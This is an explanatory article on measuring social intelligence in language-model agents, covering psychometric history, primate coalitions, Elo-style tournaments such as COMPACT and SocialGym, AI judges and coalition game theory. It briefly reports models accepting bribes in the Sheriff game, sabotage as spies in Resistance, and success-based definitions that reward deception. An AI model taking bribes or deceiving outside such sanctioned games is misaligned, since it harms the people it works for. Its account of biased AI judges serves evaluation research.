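# Evaluating social intelligence in AI agents: coalitions, hierarchies and what the measurements show

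## What does social intelligence mean, in people and in AI agents?

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and to deal with them well. Psychologists have argued for a century over whether it differs from ordinary intelligence and whether any test can measure it. Since about 2023, computer scientists have applied the term to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) generates the messages and actions. Developers increasingly put these agents in groups, where they bargain, trade, form alliances and compete.

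Researchers who study groups of AI agents report that some models are more socially intelligent than others, or that coalitions and hierarchies arise among the agents. They use "social intelligence" in at least three senses, and evidence of it in one sense may be only weak evidence of it in another. Psychologists had the same problem earlier, when they studied social intelligence in people.

### A century of tests for people

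The philosopher John Dewey introduced the term "social intelligence", according to *Reframing Social and Emotional Development of the Gifted*, but the definition that lasted is Edward Thorndike's. Thorndike's (1920) magazine article *Intelligence and Its Uses* divided intelligence into three kinds. Abstract intelligence deals with ideas and symbols, mechanical intelligence with things, and social intelligence with people. The article defined social intelligence as the ability to understand and handle other people, both adults and children, or "to act wisely in human relations".

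Thorndike expected people to differ in their strengths across the three kinds of intelligence, so that the best mechanic in a factory might fail as its foreman. Within each kind, he expected people to be fairly consistent. He thought a successful politician would usually have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. The last example suggests that he did not think acting "wisely" required honesty. He thought social intelligence would be hard to test. A tester could show a child photographs of faces and ask which lady is worried, but Thorndike doubted that pictures could replace real people. He thought a fair test would need people to respond to, time to adjust to them, and the use of voice, face and gesture.

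His definition also combines understanding people with handling them, and these abilities need not go together. A shy novelist, for example, might be very good at judging people's feelings and motives but bad at getting along with them. Later writers tended to keep one ability and drop the other. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, list several rival definitions, including the ability to get along with others (Moss and Hunt, 1927), the ability to judge feelings, moods and motives correctly (Wedeck, 1947), and a person's knowledge about the social world (Cantor and Kihlstrom, 1987).

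Psychologists still built paper tests. The best known, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, had people choose a solution to an awkward situation, remember names and faces, answer true-or-false questions about human behaviour, name the state of mind behind a remark, and pick the best ending for a joke. Its scores correlated with verbal intelligence at up to 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They did not agree with other measures of social intelligence, so people with strong verbal skills could do well even if their social skills were poor.

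This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists usually check that scores correlate with those on other tests of the same quality, and that they don't correlate too closely with scores on tests of a different one. The George Washington test did badly on both checks.

Landy recounts in *History, Her Story* that by 1960 most of the leading specialists in mental testing had given up on the idea of social intelligence. Lee Cronbach, one of the most prominent, judged that past attempts were enough to show that "this line of approach is fruitless" (quoted in Bryan and Mayer, 2021, *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*). David Wechsler, who devised the standard adult IQ test, held that social intelligence is just ordinary intelligence applied to social situations,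 and his view prevailed.

Cronbach seems to have softened his verdict later. In the 1960s a group under J. P. Guilford built a new set of tests from photographs, sounds and cartoons. Maureen O'Sullivan, who worked on them, recalls in a reply printed with Landy's piece that Cronbach looked at the results in 1970 and accepted at least one of the abilities as clearly distinct. But in 1991 Riggio and colleagues gave a later version of the battery alongside a vocabulary test and found that one common factor accounted for both sets of scores, so it was again unclear whether the battery measured a separate ability.

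Weis and Süß suspect that much of this confusion comes from the method of measurement. Their clearest example is a study by Brown and Anthony (1990), who collected intelligence test scores, people's ratings of their own social behaviour and personality, and ratings by their peers. A statistical analysis sorted the measures into three clusters by method, one each for test scores, self-ratings and peer ratings. People's ratings of their own social behaviour correlated with their ratings of their own personality, but hardly at all with their peers' ratings of them. This is a concern because recent measurement in the field has centred on self-report, according to *Quantifying social performance*.

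Measures based on watching behaviour worked better. Ford and Tisak (1983) rated how people behaved in an interview, and could distinguish these ratings from academic ability. Frederiksen and colleagues (1984) had people play a doctor questioning a patient, and found that those with higher scores on some academic measures did slightly worse. But both results come from interviews and may not hold in other settings, a limitation known as weak external validity. Someone who handles an interview well may be bad at settling a quarrel between neighbours.

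In the broadest numerical summary, Bryan and Mayer pooled 2,322 correlations from 87 studies and corrected them for the unreliability of the tests. Tests of reasoning about people (social, emotional and "personal" intelligence) correlated with one another at 0.43 on average, and at 0.29 with tests of reasoning about things, such as numbers and shapes. So reasoning about people seems to be partly separate from reasoning about things. But the social intelligence tests fit this pattern less well. They correlated at only 0.33 with one another and 0.23 with tests of emotional intelligence, which is no higher than their correlation with the tests about things.

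That leaves Wechsler's question open. In the handbook chapter *Social Intelligence* (2019), John Kihlstrom and Nancy Cantor still ask whether social intelligence is a separate kind of intelligence or general intelligence applied to social situations. They suggest treating it as knowledge that a person uses in dealing with others. The question matters at least as much for language models, which learn from text and are very good at verbal tests. A high score on a written social quiz could reflect the same verbal skill that spoiled the George Washington test.

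### Three meanings for AI agents

A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can observe, remember, send messages and act. On each turn, a surrounding program describes the situation in words and adds notes from earlier turns. The model writes a reply, which the program carries out as a message or a move. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining it. Memory, planning routines, tools and the other agents present also shape what the agent does. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore behave quite differently, so a social intelligence score applies to the model and program together.

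The older definition of social intelligence for such agents is a set of component skills. SOTOPIA, a test environment that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, is the standard example. Two agents play characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a used chair. A judge, either a person or another language model, then scores each character on seven dimensions: whether it reached its goal, behaved believably, learned anything, kept its secrets, preserved the relationship, respected social rules and gained materially. The overall score is the average of the seven. Many researchers still use lists of this kind.

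SOTOPIA improved on earlier multiple-choice quizzes because its agents have someone to respond to, as Thorndike wanted. But it scores them on a list of components, and Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) object in *Communicate-Predict-Act* that such lists can be intuitive but have no unifying principle, and that nobody has shown how the components relate to actual social performance. Averaging the scores makes the problem worse, because an agent that gets its way by breaking a rule may finish with much the same total as one that behaves impeccably and gets nothing.

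They instead define social intelligence by results, as the ability to achieve objectives in groups of varying size and make-up, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, while communicating with the others over time. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game. In a shared fishery, for example, every player wants the fish to last but would also like to take more than the rest. The definition draws on the "reward is enough" hypothesis (Silver and colleagues, 2021), which holds that pursuing reward can by itself produce the abilities we call intelligent, including social ones. Even honesty and cooperation can bring players more reward when they expect to meet again.

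A socially intelligent player should notice opponents' mistakes and adjust to them, so Shoresh and colleagues do not equate social intelligence with playing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Most lists of the component skills include theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or will do. Under this definition, whether theory of mind helps an agent win is a question for experiment, and Shoresh and colleagues examined it across eight language models and five games.

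I would rather have this definition than a list with arbitrary weights, one might say, but it has a price.

A definition based on success counts any skill that helps an agent win. If a game rewards arithmetic, good arithmetic will pass for social skill, which raises Wechsler's doubt again. The result also depends on who else is playing, since beating weak opponents proves little. And the definition ignores how the agent won, so Thorndike's confidence man would score very well.

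A third usage treats social intelligence as a property of the group, not of any member. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents. They cite an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in which populations of language-model agents settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases even when the individual agents had none, so testing the agents one at a time would have missed the bias. Conversely, a group of skilled negotiators may fail to agree on anything.

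A claim that one model is more socially intelligent than another uses the first or second meaning, while a claim that coalitions or hierarchies emerged is about the group. Readers, and sometimes researchers, treat such claims about the group as evidence that one model is more socially intelligent than another, a habit that has a history in the study of monkeys and apes.

### Why alliances and rank came to count as signs of intelligence

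In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) argues that apes need their intelligence to deal with other apes, who react, compete and scheme. He begins with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins had years of life left in them, so Ford ordered worse ones. Humphrey argues that natural selection likewise doesn't preserve more ability than an animal needs. Apes can reason better than their search for food seems to require, so he concludes that the ability must have another use.

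The best-known illustration is Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), which describes a colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. A male's rank there depended on which other chimpanzees supported him. Yeroen, an ageing male who had lost the top position, helped a younger male, Nikkie, take it. In the late 1980s, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed Humphrey's idea under the name "Machiavellian intelligence". Tactical deception became its defining criterion, and *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* reports that deception is more frequent in species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Dunbar (1998) cites both coalition formation and deception as evidence that primate social systems are unusually complex.

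A coalition is a subset of individuals who coordinate their actions or share a payoff, possibly to the exclusion of others. Managing one seems demanding, because an animal looking for an ally does best if it knows who outranks whom and who might help its opponent. In *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013) tested for knowledge of rank by playing wild female vervets recordings that simulated a low-ranking female attacking a higher-ranking one. The listeners looked longer than they did when the recording matched the real order, which suggests that they knew the other females' ranks.

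Byrne (2018), looking back over thirty years of research, writes that clear evidence for the wider hypothesis "has been more elusive". This is partly because its scope was never settled. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that social life is the main cause of intelligence, but it is hard to say what would refute the claim that social life is only one cause among many. Another objection is that competition within groups does not explain why primates live in close groups at all, given that their companions exploit them there.

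The more serious difficulty for AI agents is that coalitions and ranks do not prove cleverness, even though clever animals have both. *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model* (Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk, 2009) simulates very simple agents that may fight when they meet. Winning makes an agent more likely to win again and losing makes it less likely, a rule that can produce a ranking by itself. The paper uses the simulation to explain grooming and reconciliation without complicated reasoning by the agents.

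Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez (2012) went on to model coalitions in *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights*. Their agents avoid risky attacks, groom when anxious and tend to join nearby fights. These rules may give rise to both support in fights and its reciprocation, although biologists had regarded such support as potentially the most cognitively sophisticated social behaviour. This is partly because agents are near some individuals more often than others, so they keep joining the same few individuals' fights. An observer sees allies returning favours, although no agent keeps a record of them.

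The same pattern therefore has two explanations, and observing it is not enough to tell which is right, so this does not show that real monkeys are simple. The vervet experiment is stronger evidence because it tested what the animals knew. Researchers can also compare the coalitions or ranks they observe with a null model, which is a calculation or simulation of what chance or the environment alone would produce. They often call such patterns emergent, meaning that the patterns arise from the agents' interaction and that neither the instructions nor the rules force them, but even an emergent pattern may need very little intelligence.

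### When a group of agents counts as a society

Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from simulated societies, groups of agents that interact repeatedly in an artificial environment with its own rules. A run is one complete history of such a society. Many of these societies follow an early model, a virtual village that Park and colleagues described in 2023, where language-model agents kept daily routines, talked to one another and organised a Valentine's Day party.

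Some of these systems are arguably not societies. Lee and colleagues set four conditions that a population of agents must meet to be called one.

The first is individualized objectives, which means that each agent must have interests of its own that it could pursue even against the other agents or the system. These objectives may be identical, as when every trader in a market wants profit. A team of agents that plans, writes and reviews software does not qualify, because its members have different jobs but no interests apart from the common task.

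Second, agents need rules and governance, meaning shared constraints on what they may do and see, and some way to settle disputes. Agents that meet by chance on the open internet lack these, even if they interact often.

The third condition is autonomy, meaning the agents must make their own decisions. Conventional trading programs compete in large numbers under strict rules, but they execute strategies that people wrote in advance, so if there is a society here, its members are the firms that own the programs.

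Finally, a society needs scale and complexity. Its population must be large and in sustained contact, so that patterns can form that studying each member separately would not explain. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. A commercial chatbot with a billion users has enough copies, but they form no lasting relationships with one another.

No existing system is a full society by this standard. Lee and colleagues find that the agents in Park's village were too few and shared cooperative goals. AgentSociety, a 2025 simulation by Piao and colleagues, reached 10,000 agents but kept cooperative objectives and rules that its designers had fixed. Simulated markets give agents conflicting aims, but often have only two agents and a rigid procedure. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has the scale, but outsiders cannot tell from its public posts how much the agents decide for themselves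 and how much their users tell them to write.

Some of these judgements are open to dispute. The villagers had individual jobs and plans, and one of them ran for mayor, so whether they lacked objectives of their own depends on how strictly one reads the first condition. The fourth condition doesn't specify how many agents count as "large". Lee and colleagues also concede that the conditions can conflict, since strict rules stifle autonomy and great complexity makes causes hard to trace. An experimenter who wants to know why a coalition formed has good reason to keep the group small. The games of Shoresh and colleagues, for instance, have two to five players, enough to study bargaining and betrayal but too few to support a claim about societies.

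## Can an agent's social skill be put on a single scale?

If social intelligence is whatever lets an agent do well among others, researchers can measure it the way chess players are rated, by having agents play and giving each one a rating. In April 2026, Shoresh and colleagues did this with eight language models to find out whether one number per model could describe the results, and which habits of play were associated with winning.

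### The COMPACT tournament

The protocol is called COMPACT, after the three steps of each round: communicate, predict, act. Players first exchange a limited number of messages in pairs, in ordinary language. Each then thinks privately about the conversations and the game so far, and writes down what it expects every other player to do. Finally, all players choose their actions at the same time. The written predictions show researchers what an agent expected of the others, which they would otherwise have to guess from its moves.

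There are five games. In Coalition, some of the players can form a group and collect a benefit if they agree on how to divide it. In Scheduler, the players must settle on one option from a list that each ranks differently, and failing to agree is the worst result for everybody. Tragedy of the Commons is a shared fishery that lasts only if the players limit their catch. Survivor gives every player lives and ammunition, and the last one standing wins, so an ally is useful only for a while. In HUPI ("highest unique positive integer"), each player picks a number, and the highest number picked by only one player wins. A good choice depends on how far ahead the others are thinking.

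The rules favour no player. Everyone in Survivor starts with the same lives and ammunition (though nobody knows what the others have), everyone in Coalition has equal assets, and the preference lists in Scheduler are rotations of one another. So any difference in results must come from the players or from luck.

The eight models, all from 2025, were GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B from Alibaba, Kimi-K2 from Moonshot, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from Google and Mistral Small 3. They played in groups of two to five, and eight models can form 210 such groups. Each of the five games had two back-stories (Survivor was a fight between either cowboys or pirates), so 2,100 matches were possible. Shoresh and colleagues ran 928 of them, a little under half.

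They also ran the same games without the communication step, and the differences between models shrank a great deal. They take this as evidence that the games capture social ability and not only analytic skill. The result gives that view some support, since a model that won by calculation alone should have kept its lead without messages. But a model that was merely fluent would also have lost most of its advantage. The comparison shows that communication matters in these games, but not whether the models that were better at it understood the other players or just wrote better. The George Washington test raised the same doubt about people.

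### From wins to a rating

The standard way to turn wins and losses into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each player a single positive number, its strength. The chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A player of strength 3 should thus beat a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. An Elo rating, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo, puts the same idea on a more convenient scale by taking the logarithm, $R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$, and adding a constant. The formula then becomes

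$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

so that equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

In the COMPACT tournament, GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1603, and Mistral Small 3 had the lowest, 1420. By the Elo formula, a 183-point gap means Mistral should do better than GPT-5 in about 26% of their games. It actually did so in about a quarter of them.

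The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer estimates them from the results. It starts with a guess, such as 1500 for everyone, and works out how many wins that guess predicts. It then raises the rating of any model that won more than predicted and lowers the rating of any that won less, repeating this until the ratings make the actual results as probable as possible. Chess federations traditionally update ratings after every game instead, which makes a rating depend partly on the order of play. In *SocialGym*, a tournament of 22 social games, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) fit all the results at once to avoid this, and because six matches per pair in each game are too few for a running update to settle. Shoresh and colleagues also estimate their ratings from the whole set of games.

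The zero point is arbitrary because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates models on puzzle duels, sets one model's rating to 1000 and rates the others relative to it. A rating of 1600 in one tournament therefore can't be compared with 1600 in another that has different players.

Social games don't fit this scheme quite as well as chess does. A match between five players has no single winner and loser, so Shoresh and colleagues break it into pairs and compare the rewards of the two players in each pair (games that eliminate players one by one raise further problems). One five-player match yields ten such comparisons, which are not independent. In cooperative games, one player can also spoil the result for everyone. A model that overfishes may ruin the fishery for all five players, itself included, and because everyone's score is then about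 equally bad, comparing scores within that match would hide the damage. Shoresh and colleagues therefore also compare "parallel" matches, in which two models take turns in the same seat, playing the same game against the same opponents. If the fishery collapses with one model and survives with the other, their scores will differ.

### How much one number captures

AUC measures how well the ratings predict results. It is the probability that the ratings gave better odds to a player who won one randomly chosen comparison than to a player who lost another. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A single rating per model reached 0.67.

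The AUC is only 0.67 mostly because the models' ratings were close together, so it gives little reason to think that a single rating leaves something out. If the Elo formula were exactly right and every pair met equally often, ratings spaced like these eight would still give an AUC of only about 0.64. Shoresh and colleagues mention the bottom model's wins over the top one as a sign that the rating doesn't fully determine outcomes, but the ratings themselves predict those wins.

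A better test is whether the order of the models changes from game to game. When Shoresh and colleagues added an adjustment for each game to each model's overall rating, the AUC rose only to 0.69. They also measured how well each game's ranking agreed with the overall one, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.68. Eight models make 28 pairs, so in a typical game four or five pairs were in the opposite order from the overall ranking.

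They then tried describing each model by one to seven hidden skills, which each game could weight differently. This gave AUCs between 0.67 and 0.70, and they conclude that the more complex description adds little. The test was weaker than it sounds, because the separate ratings for each model in each game, which gave the AUC of 0.69, can already take any pattern that several differently weighted skills could produce. The hidden skills therefore had little room to improve on those ratings.

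The ratings for the separate games are more informative than any of these summaries.

| Model | Overall | Coalition | Tragedy of the Commons | Scheduler | HUPI | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1603 | 1680 | 1686 | 1539 | 1647 | 1566 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1551 | 1516 | 1594 | 1645 | 1573 | 1479 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1523 | 1556 | 1529 | 1541 | 1536 | 1477 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1514 | 1588 | 1462 | 1556 | 1443 | 1536 |
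| GPT-OSS 20B | 1488 | 1479 | 1469 | 1474 | 1581 | 1424 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 1462 | 1479 | 1472 | 1472 | 1403 | 1446 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1435 | 1411 | 1464 | 1403 | 1410 | 1423 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 1420 | 1409 | 1396 | 1459 | 1362 | 1396 |

Kimi-K2 is second in Coalition but seventh of eight in Tragedy of the Commons. Its rating is 126 points lower in the second game, which is a large drop, although the change in rank slightly overstates the difference because only ten points separate fourth place from seventh in Tragedy of the Commons. GPT-5 leads overall and in four of the games but is fourth in Scheduler, practically level with third place and 106 points behind Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 should beat Qwen3-235B 57% of the time according to the overall ratings, but only 35% of the time according to the Scheduler ratings. GPT-OSS 20B is fifth overall but second in HUPI, the game that depends most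 on abstract reasoning about numbers.

It is hard to judge how much of this is luck. Shoresh and colleagues recalculated the overall ratings 200 times from random subsets of the matches to see how much they varied. But they published no margins of error for the ratings in individual games, each of which is based on roughly a fifth of the matches.

A single scale also assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception. If one player always played rock, another paper and the third scissors, all three would get identical ratings, and the formula would predict even odds in matches whose results are certain. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) notes that researchers have long observed such cycles in games, and cites a study in which the Bradley–Terry model was a poor fit for results from about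 200 chess programs. The hidden-skills test could not have found a cycle within a game, because it still gives each model one total score per game.

Predicted results can also depend on which players are in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding copies of one player can distort the predicted result between two others, even when skill is perfectly transitive.

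### Other tournaments and newer models

Newer models have superseded all eight of these. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models for Google DeepMind and Kaggle in November 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon first and none of the eight included. The COMPACT ranking therefore describes 2025 models, but the question of whether one scale is enough still applies to newer ones, and later tournaments bear on it.

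In SocialGym, He et al. had ten models, from the very small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, play 4,588 matches and rated them on 18 competitive games. GPT-5-mini came first overall and Qwen3-1.7B last, but Qwen3-1.7B ranked first in three of the games. One was Sheriff, which ranks players by gold and in which merchants try to bribe an inspector to let contraband through. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often took the bribe, which earned them more than an inspection would but let the smuggler gain even more. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, which helped it win, though it may have done this because it didn't understand the offers.

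A single game with 54 matches per model can mislead, so results for groups of games are more convincing. In the bluffing games, He and colleagues found a statistically reliable difference between the two models in 27 of the 45 pairs, and in six of those 27 the model ranked lower overall did better. These reversals are hard to attribute to chance, and they are more direct evidence against a single scale than anything in the COMPACT data. However, an equal-weight average of the five groups of games reproduced the overall ranking almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.96). A single score can therefore summarise these models quite well but still mispredict which will win at bluffing.

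A model may need two ratings even within one game. In Resistance, a few hidden spies try to sabotage a team's missions. GPT-5-mini rated 1296 on the loyal side, the highest of the ten models, but 1076 as a spy, which put it in the middle of the ranking.

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without using games. People compared pairs of replies that 15 models had written for characters in short scenes, such as an awkward meeting between two former colleagues. The models' ranking was fairly stable within one type of scene, but it was quite different in scenes of romance or friendship than in scenes of conflict.

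Plomecka and colleagues use one rating for ten games, most of them board and card games, and acknowledge that this assumes a single transitive strength. In their first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating, 247 and 243. Opus 5 was stronger at most of the board games, while Sol won at bargaining and beat Opus 5 at poker by 118 to 82. This difference would matter to anyone choosing an agent to negotiate, but it doesn't show in the overall rating.

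A social rating may also not measure anything specifically social. Across the ten SocialGym models, the overall rating correlated at 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.89 and 0.83 with two written tests of theory of mind. Larger models tend to do better at everything, and these ten differ widely in size, so the correlations can't separate social skill from general ability. Wang and colleagues think the two are largely independent because some models that do well at coding and science did poorly in their scenes, but this evidence comes from a few pairs of models. The COMPACT study makes no such comparison, and its ranking would also fit Wechsler's view that social intelligence is ordinary intelligence applied to people.

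### What the winners did

Shoresh and colleagues also scored how each player behaved in every match, on seven measures. Three come straight from the moves and the written predictions:

- Theory of mind is how accurately a player predicted what the others would do.
- Predictability, which they also call transparency, is how accurately the others predicted that player.
- Assertiveness is how far a player's choices imposed costs on others, such as the share of its ammunition it fired in Survivor or the share of the fish it took.

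An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, scored each of the remaining four from 0 to 3. Influence is how much a player's messages affected the other players' reasoning and actions, and amenability is how much the other players' messages affected that player. Planning is how far ahead the player reasoned, and learning is how well it drew lessons from earlier rounds.

Models had recognisable habits across games. The profile of a model's seven scores in one game correlated at 0.27 with its profile in other games, while the profiles of different models in the same game correlated at −0.05. Changing the back-story made some difference, but less than changing the model. The same model's profiles under the two stories correlated at 0.39, and different models' profiles under the same story at −0.005. Shoresh and colleagues call the consistency strong. A correlation of 0.27 is clearly higher than the correlation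 between different models, but it is modest by most standards.

The two models that behaved most consistently, Kimi-K2 (0.56) and Qwen3-235B (0.48), were also among those whose ratings varied most between games. Consistent behavior evidently doesn't guarantee consistent results, because assertiveness mattered in all five games but helped in some and hurt in others.

To find out which habits were associated with winning, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts which of two players did better from the differences between their scores on those habits. They left two models out of the fitting and tested the formula on matches involving those two, so that its success could not come from identifying particular models. The AUC was 0.75, and 0.82 when each game had its own weights. Adding the models' identities raised these figures by only 0.02.

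This is well above the 0.67 for the ratings, but predicting a match result from the seven scores is easier because they come from that same match, whereas a rating describes a model in general.

Influence and predictability had the most weight in the formula, followed by learning and assertiveness. Planning and theory of mind had the least, and amenability counted against a player. Shoresh and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, and suggest that it may be better to talk, influence events and adapt than to overthink the situation. Predictability could help because a player who keeps its promises is a good partner for a deal, and most of these games reward deals.

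The low weight on theory of mind is less certain. In a two-player match, each player's theory-of-mind score is the other's predictability score, because both come from the same predictions. If A is easier to read than B, then A has necessarily read B less well than B has read A, and no formula can determine which mattered. Only larger groups and comparisons between parallel matches can separate the two. Influence and amenability are paired in the same way.

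Theory of mind may also help by increasing influence, since a player who knows what another wants can persuade it more easily. If so, in a formula that contains both measures, some of the benefit of understanding others will be counted as influence. The result shows only that accurate predictions added little once the other six scores were known, not that understanding others doesn't help.

### Can an AI judge recognise influence?

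Influence is the most important measure and the one that depends most on the judge. The judge, GPT-5 mini, read the conversation between two players along with their later private reasoning and decisions, and rated how much the conversation had affected them. If A urges B to take ten tonnes of fish and B takes ten, the judge will probably see influence, even if B meant to take ten all along. The decisions also produce the final scores, so if the judge credits influence to whichever player got the decision it wanted, its ratings partly describe who won and would predict success even if the messages had changed nothing.

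People are prone to this sort of error, overestimating how likely an outcome was once they know it happened. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues that found similar shifts in language models comparing clinical timelines. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave AI judges pairs of summaries with true, false or meaningless labels. Changing only the labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations. The effect weakened when the judge had to write down its evidence before scoring and could not change it afterwards. Neither result concerns social influence, but a COMPACT judge could at least record its interpretation of a conversation before it reads the decision.

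Shoresh and colleagues checked the judge against another model, Qwen3 Max. Of 25,847 pairs of marks, 13,961 (54%) matched exactly and 81% were within one point. On a four-mark scale, two judges choosing at random would match 25% of the time and come within one point 62.5% of the time, so these judges agreed more than chance would explain, but not closely. The average difference of 0.69 implies that in roughly a thousand cases one judge gave the lowest mark and the other the highest. Two models could also agree because they share a bias, and both of these judges had read the decisions.

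Wang and colleagues compared AI judges with human experts on pairs of replies in 152 of their social scenes. Judges chose between the replies, with four possible verdicts. The AI judges matched the experts' verdict 43% to 45% of the time, while another human matched it 84% of the time. GPT-5.4, a newer model than the COMPACT judge, did no better than the rest, and a version of Qwen3 Max did worst. Choosing the better reply is a different task from tracing influence, and partly a matter of taste, so these figures don't give the error rate of the COMPACT scores. Given the gap with humans, though, agreement between two AI judges is a poor substitute for checking against people.

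The judge saw only local information, such as one conversation and the decisions after it, yet still picked up signals that predicted the final result. Shoresh and colleagues count this as further validation, but it would also be expected if the judge were inferring the result from the decisions. SocialGym has a similar problem. An AI judge's scores agreed with the game results in 92.5% of comparisons, but the judge had read the results in the transcript, and agreement fell to 81% when the score for reaching one's goal was excluded. Shoresh and colleagues say that they will seek human validation, and that their findings so far apply only to games among language models.

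Having people mark the transcripts would not entirely solve the problem, because people are also prone to hindsight bias. A more direct test is to change the message and see whether the decision changes. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for simple two-player games, replaying each decision with the partner's message removed or replaced with unrelated text and measuring how the probability of each move shifts. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) uses the same approach for agents that solve problems together. Experimenters can return a language model to the moment before a decision as often as they like, which is impossible with a person. In the fishery, they could delete A's message, let B decide again twenty times, and count how often B still took ten tonnes. However, the method holds the earlier rounds fixed, so it would miss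 any influence a player had gained by earning B's trust in those rounds.

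## How can coalition formation be measured?

Ratings describe individual agents, so measuring how groups form requires a different theory. When two agents bargain, the main question is whether they reach an agreement and on what terms. With three or more, according to *The Online Coalition Game*, the question is often who reaches an agreement and who is left out. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies this, starts from what each possible group could earn. Researchers can use those values to work out which groups should last, and whether an agent that changes partners has made a mistake or found a better deal. In many simulated societies the values are unknown, so researchers have to infer coalitions from votes, gifts and messages.

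### What each group can earn

The characteristic function, written $v$, gives the total that each group could earn without help from anyone else. For three players it consists of seven numbers, with one for each player alone, one for each pair and one for all three. In the three-player majority game, the players have 300 to divide, and any two can take the whole sum. A single player therefore earns 0, while each pair and the full group earn 300.

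A division of the money belongs to the core if it pays out exactly what all the players can earn together, and no group could earn more by itself than its members receive. If $N$ is the set of all players and $x_i$ is what player $i$ receives, the conditions are

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every group } S$$

The core is empty because no division of the 300 gives each of the three pairs at least 300. Adding up what the three pairs receive counts every player twice, so the pairs' amounts would have to sum to at least 900 and the players' shares to at least 450, but there is only 300 to share.

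This means that some player can always make a better offer. Suppose A and B agree to take 150 each. C then offers A 200 and keeps 100. B responds by offering C an even split, which raises C's share from 100 to 150 and leaves A with nothing, so A has a reason to bid again. An agent that changes partners every round of this game may just be accepting each better offer, so a high number of switches is not evidence of poor social skill. Whether this also holds for the Coalition game in COMPACT depends on what its groups can earn.

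Loyalty isn't necessarily a mistake either. In *The Core*, lecture notes that work through this game, Narahari (2012) warns that an empty core does not predict any particular outcome. Players may turn down a better offer because they fear that the next round of bargaining will leave them with nothing, or because a contract binds them. People do seem to settle into a pattern, though. In *Equal division among the few*, by Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025), people played a three-person game with an empty core, in groups that were reshuffled at random between games. More than 86% of the coalitions that formed were pairs. Players often proposed three-person coalitions in the early rounds, but others frequently rejected them, and equal splits became much more common over time.

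A small change in the rules can reverse how we should interpret an agent's behaviour. Suppose A can take the 300 with either B or C, but B and C can't take it without A. The core now contains only one division, in which A gets everything, because B and C can each undercut any deal the other makes with A. An agent in A's position that accepts an even split has bargained badly (or generously), though the same split would be reasonable in the ordinary majority game.

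Even when the core isn't empty, people often fail to reach it. In a glove game, some players own left gloves and others right gloves, and only matched pairs are worth anything. Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, ran 62 such games with human players, who formed the coalitions predicted by the core in only about 42% of the games. If AI agents reach the core half the time, an experimenter should compare that rate with the human one before judging them incompetent.

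The Shapley value answers a different question, how much each player contributes. Imagine the players joining one at a time, each receiving the amount by which its arrival raises what the group can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, the sum runs over every group $S$ that does not include $i$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.

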